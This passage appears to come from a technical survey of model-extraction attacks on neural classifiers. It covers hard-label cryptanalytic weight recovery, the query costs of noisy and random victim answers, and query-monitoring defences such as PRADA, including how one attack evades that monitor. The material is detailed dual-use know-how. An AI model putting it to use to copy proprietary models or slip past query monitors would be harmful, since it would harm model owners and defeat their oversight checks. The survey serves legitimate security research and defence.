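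### Recovering one layer at a time

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed that these bends can be enough to recover a deep network's weights. Their attack repeats the following steps for each layer, starting with the one closest to the input:

1. Find intersection points, where the decision boundary meets a neuron's activation boundary (the set of inputs at which that neuron switches). The attacker uses bisection to find two nearby points on the decision boundary, then continues in a straight line through them. Where the boundary leaves the line, a neuron has switched.
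2. Group the intersection points that belong to the same neuron.
3. Calculate the neuron's weights up to an unknown multiple, which may be negative. The literature calls this its signature.
4. Determine the sign, which shows on which side of its activation boundary the neuron is on.

At each intersection point, the attacker also measures the boundary's normal on both sides. To do so, the attacker takes a small step along one input, then bisects along another to find the distance back to the boundary. The ratio of the two steps gives the ratio of the normal's entries for those two inputs. For a 784-pixel picture of a digit, each normal takes 783 such searches.

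The grouping step is easiest to picture with three inputs. A first-layer neuron's activation boundary is then a plane, and it meets the decision boundary along a crease. The decision boundary's normals on either side of the crease give the crease's direction. Two creases from the same neuron lie in the same plane, while creases from different neurons almost never do. The neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to this plane, so the plane also gives the signature.

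For the next layer, the attacker runs every intersection point through the layers already recovered and works with the outputs instead of the original inputs. This requires the sign, because without it the attacker doesn't know which neurons output zero at a given point.

The attacker also can't learn the weights connecting a neuron to the next layer from points where that neuron outputs zero, so the attacker needs points at which different neurons are on. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, a few thousand intersection points were enough for the early layers, but later layers could need millions.

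To find the target neuron's sign, Carlini and colleagues walk along the decision boundary in both directions from an intersection point until a neuron in a later layer switches. The target neuron passes changes on to later layers only when it is active, so later neurons usually switch sooner on the side where it is active. Each comparison of the two directions gives one vote on the sign, and if the votes are right only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 of them to be 99% confident.

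Some quantities remain unknown however many labels the attacker collects. The order of the neurons within a layer and each neuron's positive scale are arbitrary, because the next layer's weights can compensate for changes to them. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function of the input to each, also leaves every label unchanged.

The unknown scale matters if the attacker also wants the victim's probabilities. Doubling the logits of a two-class victim turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.88 without changing the label. A surrogate recovered from hard labels can therefore match the victim's every decision but give different probabilities. The attacker also can't learn anything from hard labels about a neuron that never affects the decision boundary.

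### From logits to labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced the layer-by-layer approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), for attackers who see the logits at high precision. Cryptographers call this level of access the soft-label setting, although it reveals more than ordinary probabilities do. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 attack recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. But the attack tried the possible combinations of the neurons' signs, and each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations.

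In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. They reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but assumed the attacker already had all the signatures. Foerster and colleagues then found that signature recovery failed in practice beyond the third layer.

Liu and colleagues (Eurocrypt 2026) traced this failure to two causes. The attacker sometimes had too few independent equations, and sometimes mistook neurons in later layers for neurons in the target layer. After correcting for both, they used only inputs and logits to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of just eight neurons each. The copy's output was within 0.036% of the victim's on 73% of the input space.

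*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, Asiacrypt 2024) introduced the first hard-label attack. It handled only two classes and networks with at most four hidden neurons. One of these networks had 100,489 parameters, but only because it had 25,120 inputs, and copying it took about 107 million queries. Carlini and colleagues describe the number of queries as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues estimate that it doubles with each added neuron. The amount of computation grows even faster, roughly as 2^(n²) for n neurons.

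Carlini and colleagues presented an attack at Eurocrypt in 2025 that removed the exponential search for signs. They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons, but their experiment used information that a real attacker would not have. They calculated normals from the victim's weights instead of measuring them with queries, and assumed that they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. Recovering the signatures still took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. These times exclude grouping the intersection points, which they estimate would take weeks with a simple implementation. The experiment supports the individual steps, but doesn't show that a real attacker could carry out the whole attack.

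Their claim of polynomial time also needs qualifying. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo point out that a neuron rarely bends the boundary if it is almost always on. Finding a point where it switches becomes exponentially harder with depth, and ignoring the neuron leaves a significant error in the copy.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, works without seeing the neuron switch on or off. When a neuron is always on, its ReLU has no effect, so the attacker can combine its weights with those of the next layer and recover them from the bends that the next layer causes. This doesn't help with every network. Jagielski and colleagues' networks with a tiny hidden pocket still require an enormous search in the worst case, and Carlini and colleagues exclude networks built to resist their attack.

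### Finding signs without extra queries

Walking along the boundary is difficult without access to the victim's internals. The attacker must distinguish real bends from measurement errors and repeat the walk hundreds of times for each neuron. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) instead infers the sign from normals the attacker has already measured.

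The method uses the relation v_on = v_off + β·w, where v_on and v_off are the on-side and off-side normals and w is the neuron's weight vector. Because only the on-side normal includes the β·w term, it should usually be more closely aligned with the signature. The attacker measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between each normal and the signature, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they are parallel. Since β can be positive or negative, the attacker squares the cosines before comparing them.

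A single comparison is weak evidence, so the attacker averages over many intersection points. In Ito and colleagues' simplified model of a 128-neuron layer, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.13 on the off side and 0.22 on the on side. About 45 intersection points are then enough to tell the sides apart reliably.

The simple comparison fails in the deeper layers of trained networks because earlier layers stretch some directions much more than others, and training can give several neurons similar weights. Ito and colleagues correct for the stretching and reduce the influence of directions that many neurons in the layer share.

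The researchers tested the corrected method on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 intersection points per neuron. It recovered 506 of the 510 signs tested in layers two to five. Boundary walking recovered 337 (66%) from the same points, and guessing would recover about half. Fifty points are too few for boundary walking, so the comparison shows how much data each method needs, not which is more accurate with unlimited data. Both methods were also given exact normals, signatures and earlier layers, so the 506 out of 510 was achieved under ideal conditions.

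They corrected the other four signs with a geometric test, which the toy victim can illustrate. If the attacker knows that only x2 bypasses the hidden neuron, the boundary should not depend on x1 when the neuron is off. The boundary's normal is (0,1) on the left, with no x1 component, and (−1,1) on the right, so the neuron is off on the left.

In a larger network, the off-side normal must be a linear combination of the other neurons' weight vectors. In a first layer with 128 neurons and 784 inputs, the other 127 vectors span at most 127 dimensions. The on-side normal will almost certainly lie outside that span, so one intersection point usually reveals the sign. In deeper layers, the other neurons' vectors usually span all the available dimensions until the attacker knows enough signs to exclude the neurons that are off.

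*Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another method that uses normals at intersection points, and claims exact recovery of all signs in polynomial time.

### A complete attack on trained networks

Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack using only hard labels, which they describe as the first such demonstration on trained deep networks of this type. Carlini and colleagues had added a complete attack to a later version of their paper, but their victim was an untrained network with 32 inputs and weights chosen to be at right angles to one another. Ito and colleagues argue that this makes the signs much easier to find.

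The new attack has to reject false neurons. In deep layers, creases caused by the next layer can pass the grouping test, and so can creases that lie on the same flat piece of decision boundary. The attacker catches the first kind by predicting where else the supposed neuron should bend the boundary and checking for a bend there. The attacker catches the second kind by comparing the supposed neuron's weights with the measured normals, because a piece of decision boundary will match those normals too closely.

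Some weights are also missing because the neuron feeding them is off at every collected point. The attacker searches for a new intersection point where that neuron is on, or uses cross-layer extraction if no such point exists.

The victims had 784 inputs, ten classes and hidden layers of 16 neurons. The neuron counts below include the ten outputs, and the times cover only the calculation of signatures.

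| Victim | Queries | Neurons recovered | Time for signatures | Agreement on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 74 of 74 | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 106 billion | 103 of 106 | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 74 of 74 | 2.5 minutes | 100.00% |
| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 106 billion | 105 of 106 | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

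Finding the signs took less than two minutes for each four-layer network. In the six-layer networks, a single layer could take ten minutes.

Collecting intersection points took nearly all the queries. Each four-layer network required 20,000 points and each six-layer network 400,000, at about 265,000 queries per point, probably because each point needs two normals with 784 entries each. The reported running times exclude this stage. A service that answered 1,000 queries per second would take two months to answer the 5.3 billion queries for a four-layer network and more than three years to answer the 106 billion for a six-layer one. At $0.0001 per answer, the price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for Amazon, the queries would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million. The smaller victims have only 13,546 parameters, and anyone with a set of labelled digits could train a similar network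 on a laptop.

The copies are nevertheless nearly exact. With each neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1, the largest error in any recovered hidden neuron was less than 0.00001. Agreement was also 40 points above the 60% that Jagielski and colleagues' two clothing classifiers reached on random pixels. The victims and the random inputs differed, but it is hard to see how these differences could explain the gap.

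Agreement on Gaussian inputs, in which each pixel value comes from a bell curve centred on zero, may differ from agreement on real images. About half of the values in a Gaussian input are negative, while ordinary pictures have no negative pixel values. The attack also doesn't recover neurons that are on for 1% or less of Gaussian inputs, and some of these neurons might respond often to handwriting. Ito and colleagues suggest that these missing neurons and numerical errors may explain the remaining disagreements. Missing neurons can't explain the lowest score, 98.48%, because the attack recovered every neuron in that network.

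An attacker who only wants to classify digits can get a similar result with far fewer queries. Moshruba and Parsa's best surrogate agreed with a different digit classifier on 98.4% of test images after 102,400 queries, about a fifty-thousandth of the smallest number in the table. Recovering the weights is worthwhile mainly for an attacker who needs to know the boundary where a trained surrogate is likely to get it wrong.

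### Why small errors in the normals matter

The attacker finds a crease by calculating where two flat pieces meet. If they meet at a shallow angle, a small error in one measured normal moves the calculated crease far from the true one. Suppose the boundary is x2 = 0 to the left of x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.01·x1 to the right. The attacker finds the point (1, 0.01) exactly but measures the slope there as 0.011. The two lines then appear to meet at x1 = 0.09 instead of 0, an error about 90 times as large as the error in the slope.

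Measurement error also disturbs the grouping. Creases from the same first-layer neuron lie in one plane, but errors make the measured creases deviate slightly from it, so the attacker must decide how much deviation to accept. The attack splits one neuron's creases into several groups if the limit is too strict, and if it is too loose, merges creases from different neurons and calculates a weight vector that belongs to none of them.

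Errors carry over from layer to layer because the attacker uses the weights already recovered to calculate the inputs to each deeper layer. A slightly wrong weight in the first layer shifts every point used to calculate the second layer's weights. A wrong sign is worse, since the attacker will treat a neuron as off exactly where it is on.

Chen and colleagues measured how the precision of boundary points affects the recovered parameters of a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons. When they located boundary points to within 10⁻¹², the largest error in any parameter was about 0.0007. Tightening this to 10⁻¹⁴ reduced the error to about 0.000005 and took only 14% more queries, because each extra bisection step halves the error in a point's location. An attacker can therefore gain much more precision with few extra queries, provided that the victim accepts inputs that differ so slightly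 and computes accurately enough to distinguish them.

### What the attacker needs

Few public services offer that precision. Chen, Carlini, Ito and their colleagues all assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input, and Chen and colleagues specify that the victim calculates with 64-bit numbers. A typical image file has only 256 levels per colour, and deployed networks often calculate with 32 bits or fewer. Suppose a boundary plotted against two pixel values has a slope of 1.001. Over the full range of 255 steps, it moves only about a quarter of a step away from a line with a slope of 1, so the attacker may not be able to tell the two slopes apart from labels on valid images. The attacker could still average over changes to many pixels, but the published attacks don't work this way.

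The attacker must also know how many layers the victim has and how many neurons are in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses this requirement, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.

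The hard-label attacks described here handle only fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Such networks classify photographs poorly. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim was 52% accurate, while the ResNet victims in many surrogate attacks were about 95% accurate. Convolution is also linear, so a convolutional network with ReLU neurons still has a boundary made of flat pieces. But a larger network has many more neurons to separate, and Ito and colleagues' query count rose twentyfold when they added two layers of 16 neurons.

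Finally, the attack needs every label to be right. A single wrong label can send a bisection into the wrong half of its interval, and finding one intersection point takes about 265,000 queries. If the victim gave a wrong label once in 100,000 queries, the attacker would get two or three wrong labels per point on average.

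## Random and ambiguous answers from the victim

Bisection and the attacks that recover a network's weights both fail if a single label is wrong. A label is wrong here if it puts an input on the wrong side of the victim's decision boundary, regardless of the input's true class.

An unexpected answer can have four explanations, and asking again helps with only some of them:

| Explanation | Example | Does repeating the query help? |
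|---|---|---|
| Fresh random error | Every answer has a separate 10% chance of being flipped | Yes, if the right label is the most common one |
| Repeated error | The service stores a flipped answer and returns it every time | No |
| Input that fits no class | A form full of random numbers always gets "default" | No, because the label is not an error |
| Near-tie | The score is within rounding error of the threshold | Only if the rounding changes from run to run |

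An attacker who repeats a query and always gets the same label can rule out frequent random errors drawn anew each time, but not a wrong label that the victim returns every time. Training a surrogate on many inputs may reduce the effect of such an error, because correct labels on similar inputs can outweigh an isolated wrong one.

Consistent answers to strange inputs need no correction. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers help train the surrogate when the victim returns soft labels.

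### Near-ties and rounding

Computers round numbers to a fixed precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Graphics processors often add terms as they become ready, so the order can change between runs. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured the effect on a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. They chose a point exactly on the boundary, where the score should be zero, and ran the classifier 1,000 times. The score varied by up to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. When they moved the point away from the boundary, its label stopped changing between runs at a distance of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁹. When they simulated other orders of addition, the label could change up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary, and lower precision increased this distance.

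An attacker who wants the bank's threshold to within 0.001 will not notice these label changes. An attacker recovering weights might, because Chen and colleagues located boundary points to within 10⁻¹² or less. That is hundreds of times narrower than the band in which Shanmugavelu and colleagues saw labels change, although the two experiments used different models and inputs.

Rounding can also cause repeated errors. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that the same model can give the same input different labels on different hardware. An attacker who repeats a query may get the same doubtful label every time if the service always uses one type of machine, or different labels if it uses several.

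Rounding hardly matters for ordinary inputs. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that rerunning five models gave exactly the same outputs, and that converting them to other software at strict 32-bit precision changed no decisions on the test data. Compressing models to 8-bit numbers had a much larger effect. Two builds of one image classifier, compressed the same way but calibrated on different samples, disagreed on 3.4% of inputs, and two builds of another disagreed on 4.2%. If an owner replaced one such build with another during an attack, a similar share of the labels the attacker had already collected could no longer match the model's answers.

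### What repetition costs

If each of the bank's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten bisection steps get the right answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The attacker can instead submit each query several times and keep the most common label. With five answers, the vote is wrong only if at least three of them are. The table shows how well this works:

| Error rate of one answer | Error rate of a five-answer vote | Answers needed for a 1% error rate |
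|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 5.8% | 13 |
| 40% | 31.7% | about 130 |
| 49% | 48.1% | about 13,500 |

If 10% of the victim's answers are wrong, getting five answers per step raises the chance of a correct bisection from 35% to 92% but takes 50 queries instead of 10. If 40% are wrong, five answers per step hardly help.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a general bound for victims with two classes. Suppose an attack needs q queries when every label is right, and no input's error rate exceeds ρ, which is below one half. Then voting needs at most

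8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is the accepted chance that any of the votes is wrong. For ten bisection steps with 10% errors and δ = 5%, the bound is 662 queries. It is a loose bound, since seven answers per step, or 70 queries in total, already give a 97% chance that every vote is right. But it correctly shows that the cost rises steeply as errors approach one half. The factor 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 12.5 at an error rate of 10%, 200 at 40% and 20,000 at 49%.

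The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent draws, so the bound doesn't apply when the victim repeats the same error. With more than two classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class victim returns the right label 40% of the time and each of the other nine about 6.7% of the time, the right label will still usually get the most votes.

### Using noisy answers without repeating them

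When the victim's errors are random each time, even on a repeated query, an attacker can correct for them with fewer queries than repetition takes. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) compares repetition with a method that keeps every candidate boundary and changes only their weights. After each answer, the attacker multiplies the weights of the candidates that agree with it by 1 − β and the weights of those that disagree by β, where β is a number between the highest error rate and one half. The attacker then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and queries the input on which the weighted candidates are most evenly split.

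Suppose the bank answers "default" at 0.5 and β is 0.1, about the same as the error rate. Thresholds above 0.5 now have 90% of the weight, and those below have 10%. The next query is at about 0.72, which splits the weight in half. If the first answer was wrong and the threshold is 0.3, most later answers will be "repay", and the weight will gradually move back below 0.5, whereas ordinary bisection would never search below 0.5 again.

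For many kinds of boundary, including linear ones, the paper proves that a slightly randomised version of this method needs a number of queries proportional to log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidates. This is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The bound for voting has an extra logarithmic factor, which the paper conjectures is unavoidable when the attacker repeats queries.

A label that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 + p·log2(p) + (1 − p)·log2(1 − p) bits, which is 0.53 bits for p = 10% and 0.029 bits for p = 40%. Finding one of about a thousand intervals takes ten bits, so the rough minimum is 19 queries at a 10% error rate and 344 at 40%. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses this kind of ratio, bits needed divided by bits per label, as the natural target for a noisy search. Repeating the query at each of ten bisection steps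 and taking the majority label would need about 1,600 queries at a 40% error rate for a 95% chance of success.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied the 64-input linear classifier with 900 queries when every label was correct. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, a noise-tolerant algorithm took 36,546 queries to reach the same precision, or $3.65 at Amazon's price. The two counts come from different algorithms, so noise may not explain the whole difference. Making all 900 original labels reliable by voting would take about 320,000 queries. The noise-tolerant algorithm needs fewer, but it has to know the error rate in advance.

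### When errors cluster near the boundary

The calculations so far assume the same error rate everywhere, but a victim with random outputs is often least reliable near its boundary. Suppose the bank's model always predicts "default" below a credit score of 0.65 and always "repay" above 0.75, and the chance of "repay" rises linearly in between. The decision boundary is at 0.70, where the two labels are equally likely. The label is never wrong at 0.60, but it is wrong 40% of the time at 0.69 and 49% of the time at 0.699.

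A vote with a 1% error rate therefore takes about 130 answers at a score of 0.69 and about 13,500 at 0.699. Each time the attacker gets ten times closer to the boundary, the number of answers needed rises about a hundredfold. The labels that need the most answers are also the least important. A surrogate with its threshold at 0.699 picks the less likely label for scores between 0.699 and 0.70. This lowers its chance of matching any one of the victim's answers there by at most 2 percentage points, because the victim is almost equally likely to give either label.

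Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a more difficult victim, which Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang had designed to resist copying. For each query, the victim draws a new linear classifier at random from a group of similar ones. Nearly all of these classifiers agree far from the boundary, but they often disagree close to it.

The noise-tolerant algorithm failed against this victim. It constructs queries close to the boundary, where the victim's labels were wrong about half the time on average and more than half the time for some inputs. Voting on those inputs can make the attacker more confident in the wrong label.

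A simpler query policy succeeded, in which the attacker submits inputs in random directions, adds up those labelled "positive" and subtracts those labelled "negative". For example, if the boundary is the horizontal axis, (1,1) and (−1,1) are "positive" and (1,−1) and (−1,−1) are "negative". The result is (0,4), which is perpendicular to the boundary. With many random inputs, the parts along the boundary cancel out, while the perpendicular part keeps growing as long as labels are right more often than wrong.

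This method needs far more queries than the 900 that were enough without noise. Getting the surrogate's weight vector within about 0.1 of the victim's took up to 10,000 queries, and getting within 0.001 took about 10 million, which would cost $1,000. Still, the method shows that searching for the boundary can be a mistake when the victim's answers there are random.

### More wrong labels or more harmful ones

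Noise might affect queries near the boundary more because they collect more wrong labels, or because each wrong label does more harm there than elsewhere. Repeating queries to correct the labels could solve the first problem, but the second may come from the query policy itself.

The first effect can be large. In the bank example, scores chosen evenly between 0 and 1 get a wrong label 2.5% of the time, because only a tenth of them fall between 0.65 and 0.75, where the average error rate is 25%. Scores chosen between 0.69 and 0.71 get a wrong label 45% of the time.

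In bisection, wrong answers are most common close to the boundary, but wrong answers there cause the smallest errors in the estimate. If the bank wrongly answers "repay" at 0.5, every later query will be below 0.5 and, if answered correctly, will return "default". The search ends near 0.5, which is 0.2 from the true boundary at 0.7. A wrong answer at 0.703 leaves the search near 0.703, an error of only 0.003.

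Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested both explanations on trained models. The preprint is about active learning with unreliable human labels, not model extraction, but the query policies are similar. It compares random selection with margin-based uncertainty sampling, using a logistic regression that starts with 20 correct labels and acquires 100 more, five at a time. Uy repeated every comparison 100 times on three datasets, covering breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope (MAGIC).

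With correct labels, uncertainty sampling did better than random choice on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) over the whole run. Uy then added errors at eight average rates from 2.5% to 30%. In one version, every label was equally likely to be wrong. In the other, errors were more common near the boundary of a separate reference model, but no label had more than a 45% chance of being wrong. Uy generated each label in advance, so repeating a query would have returned the same error.

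On the breast tumour data, errors concentrated near the boundary reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling more than evenly spread errors did. The difference was clear at six of the eight error rates, where the extra loss was 0.8 to 1.3 points. On the banknote and telescope data, the difference was not clear at any error rate. Even with 30% errors, uncertainty sampling outperformed random choice on average on every dataset.

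To test whether wrong labels near the boundary do more harm, Uy compared two sets of uncertainty-sampling runs. In the first, the errors were near the boundary. In the second, they were spread evenly, at a rate that roughly matched the first set's share of wrong labels (15%, for example). Any remaining difference between the sets should then come from where the errors were.

Uy found no reliable evidence that errors near the boundary do extra harm. Only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both on the telescope data. In both, models trained with errors near the boundary did better, by 1.4 points at an average error rate of 10% and by 1.9 points at 15%. Uy doesn't explain this, but it may be because logistic regression penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one, so a wrong label far from the boundary can distort the model more.

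The location of errors may still matter, despite these results. The comparison matched the share of wrong labels only on average and only at the end of the run. The reference model was a random forest (a large group of decision trees), so its boundary may have differed from that of the logistic regression. Deep networks trained on thousands of a victim's answers could also respond differently.

### How random outputs limit agreement

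If a victim's outputs are random, even a perfect copy of its boundary won't match every answer. Moshruba and Parsa studied this with spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Their victims turn each image into random pulses over ten time steps. A pixel's brightness sets its chance of producing a pulse at each step, so a pixel at 70% brightness produces seven on average. The victim draws new pulses for every query, so it can label the same image differently each time.

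Suppose such a victim labels a blurred digit "7" 60% of the time and "1" 40% of the time. A surrogate that always answers "7" will match 60% of the victim's answers, and no surrogate can do better. Output consistency is the average of this highest probability over a set of inputs:

output consistency = average over x of the largest p_c(x)

where p_c(x) is the chance that the victim gives input x the label c. It is the highest agreement that any surrogate can expect when the researchers query the victim once per input. A deterministic victim has an output consistency of 1.

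Moshruba and Parsa estimated it by querying each input 25 times and calculating how often the victim returned its most frequent label. This slightly overstates the consistency of very uncertain inputs. If two labels are equally likely, the more frequent one will make up about 58% of 25 answers on average, although the true figure is 50%. They found:

| Dataset | Output consistency, test images | Output consistency, random pixels |
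|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.997 | 0.636 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.959 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.809 | 0.547 |

The victims were less consistent on random pixels, by a wide margin for two of the datasets and by a smaller one for clothing. An attacker who queries such a victim with random pixels therefore has to deal with both unfamiliar inputs and random errors.

Moshruba and Parsa ran their four query policies against both spiking and deterministic victims on all three datasets. On images of random pixels, surrogates agreed with the spiking victims 19.1 percentage points less often, on average, than with the deterministic ones. When they divided each agreement figure by the victim's output consistency, the gap shrank to 3.9 points. With Papernot's step on digits, for example, agreement was 37.8% for the spiking victim and 60.0% for the deterministic one. Dividing 37.8% by the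 spiking victim's consistency of 0.636 gives about 59.5%, which removes almost all of the difference.

They conclude that random outputs explain most of the gap, rather than a boundary that is harder to copy. That is reasonable for the average, but individual differences were large and went in opposite directions. After the correction, the spiking victim's figure ranged from 43 points below the deterministic one (COLOR on clothing) to 54 points above it (COLOR on CIFAR-10). The typical size of the difference fell only from about 25 points to 21. Agreement on random pixels also varied by up to 18 points between runs of the same attack.

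The correction can inflate the score of a surrogate that never chooses the victim's most likely label. For the blurred digit, a surrogate that always answered "1" would agree with 40% of the victim's answers, and dividing by 0.6 would raise its score to 67%. Comparing surrogates with the most frequent of the 25 labels would have avoided this problem.

The comparison on digits and clothing was also unequal because the random images and many of the attack queries contained negative pixel values, which the spiking victim treated as zero but the surrogate processed unchanged. Testing a spiking victim that receives the same pixel values at every time step, and so answers deterministically, would show more directly how much of the resistance comes from randomness.

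### What five-answer votes recover

Moshruba and Parsa also had the attacker query each input five times and keep the most common answer, to reduce noise in the labels. This attack used Papernot's step on the spiking digit victim. Repeats counted toward the budget of 102,400 queries, so the attacker could label only 20,480 different inputs.

| | Deterministic victim, one answer | Spiking victim, one answer | Spiking victim, five-answer vote |
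|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on test digits | 96.1% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Agreement on random pixels, divided by consistency | 60.0% | 59.5% | 65.8% |
| Adversarial examples that got any other label | 52.7% | 24.5% | 63.6% |
| Adversarial examples that got a chosen label | 11.4% | 1.9% | 12.0% |

Voting raised targeted transfer from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same rate as for the deterministic victim, even though the attacker had only a fifth as many different inputs. Better labels evidently helped more than extra inputs here. The non-targeted figure is less informative because a random change of label also counts as a success.

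Voting restored targeted transfer to the deterministic level, but that level was only 11.4%. With the policy that moves inputs toward random classes, targeted transfer fell much further, from 50.3% for the deterministic victim to 15.4% for the spiking one. The researchers did not test voting with that policy, so it isn't clear whether repetition would recover the larger loss.

Agreement on ordinary digits stayed near 90% with or without voting. Random labels on those digits can't explain the shortfall, since the victim's output consistency on them was 0.997. A shortage of inputs is also an unlikely cause, since 800 queries were enough to reach about 90% against the deterministic victim.

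A smaller effect appeared in separate runs, where average agreement with the spiking victim peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 single-answer queries and then fell to 85.9%. Agreement declined in two of the three runs. Noisy labels probably explain the decline, because the altered digits look less like real ones as the attack continues, and the victim's labels for them probably become less reliable. With voting, agreement did not decline, but it didn't rise above its earlier level either.

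Moshruba and Parsa don't explain the remaining gap of about 6 points. The surrogate had the same architecture as the deterministic victim but not the spiking one, and the two victims treated negative pixels differently. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but both were also present in the clothing experiments, where the surrogates agreed with the spiking victim about as often as with the deterministic one.

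## Altered answers and query monitoring as defences

A defence against model extraction has to keep the model's answers useful to paying customers. Most published defences assume that attack queries differ from ordinary ones, for example in their spacing, their resemblance to the victim's data, their closeness to the decision boundary or the number of accounts that send them. Others alter every answer in a way meant to harm only those who train a model on the answers.

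### Unnaturally spaced queries

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect attacks that alter known inputs. It examines the distances between all the queries from one client rather than judging each query alone. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the researchers expected the distances between a customer's images to do the same. An attacker who alters earlier images controls these distances. With Papernot's step, every pixel of a 784-pixel digit changes by 0.1, so the new image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, provided no pixel reaches the end of its range. Hundreds of such queries produce a spike at 2.8 in the distribution.

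For each new query, PRADA does the following:

1. It measures the distance to the nearest stored query that got the same label, and adds this distance to the client's list.
2. It stores the query if the distance is large enough. The cut-off is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances for queries already stored in that class.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it discards those over three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the rest. This number is close to 1 for normally distributed data and lower for other data.
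4. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold δ, which the owner sets.

The researchers tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for digits and one for traffic signs. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before the alarm:

| Victim and threshold | Tramèr's line search | Papernot's step | T-RND I-FGSM | COLOR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested | 0% |
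| Signs, δ = 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 | 0% |
| Signs, δ = 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 | 0.6% |
| Signs, δ = 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences |

The line search started with 5,000 random queries, and the other attacks started with 100 real digits or 430 real signs. Most alarms therefore came soon after the attacker switched to constructed queries. An owner who blocks the client at that point limits the surrogate to what it learned from the starting images. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments, a surrogate trained on the starting digits agreed with the victim about 72% of the time.

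The abstract's claim of full detection with no false positives covers only earlier attacks. PRADA missed the researchers' own T-RND I-FGSM attack at two of the three thresholds for traffic signs, because the attack's large steps produced distances like those between natural pictures. Raising the threshold δ to 0.94 caught the attack, but also caused many false alarms when a simulated client sent 30 pictures of the same sign, each taken from closer. A self-driving car would send similar pictures, so the highest threshold may be unusable for customers who need a traffic-sign classifier.

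Natural images are harder to flag because they don't look unusual to PRADA. To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated honest customers who each sent 6,000 randomly chosen images, including real digits. An attacker who sends random real digits looks exactly like these customers, and a few hundred are enough to make a good copy of the model. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) also point out in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* that PRADA doesn't generalise to attacks that use only natural data, such as Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief.

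### Queries that move in one direction

Thesia and Suthar designed a defence against attacks whose images look natural, including their own DiMEx. It combines a check on each query with a check on the client's recent history.

The check on each query uses several small models, which the owner trains on different parts of the victim's training data. The defence flags a query if too few of these models give it the same label as the victim. This should catch images that exploit peculiarities of the victim's decision boundary.

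The history check records the victim's internal representation of each query, a list of numbers from the layer before the output. It then compares the change in these numbers from one query to the next with the change that follows, using the cosine of the angle between them. A high average cosine means the queries keep moving in the same direction, as they might if an attacker were gradually improving them.

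The researchers tested the defence against DiMEx on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost by ordinary users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | none | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| Model consensus only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Query history only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

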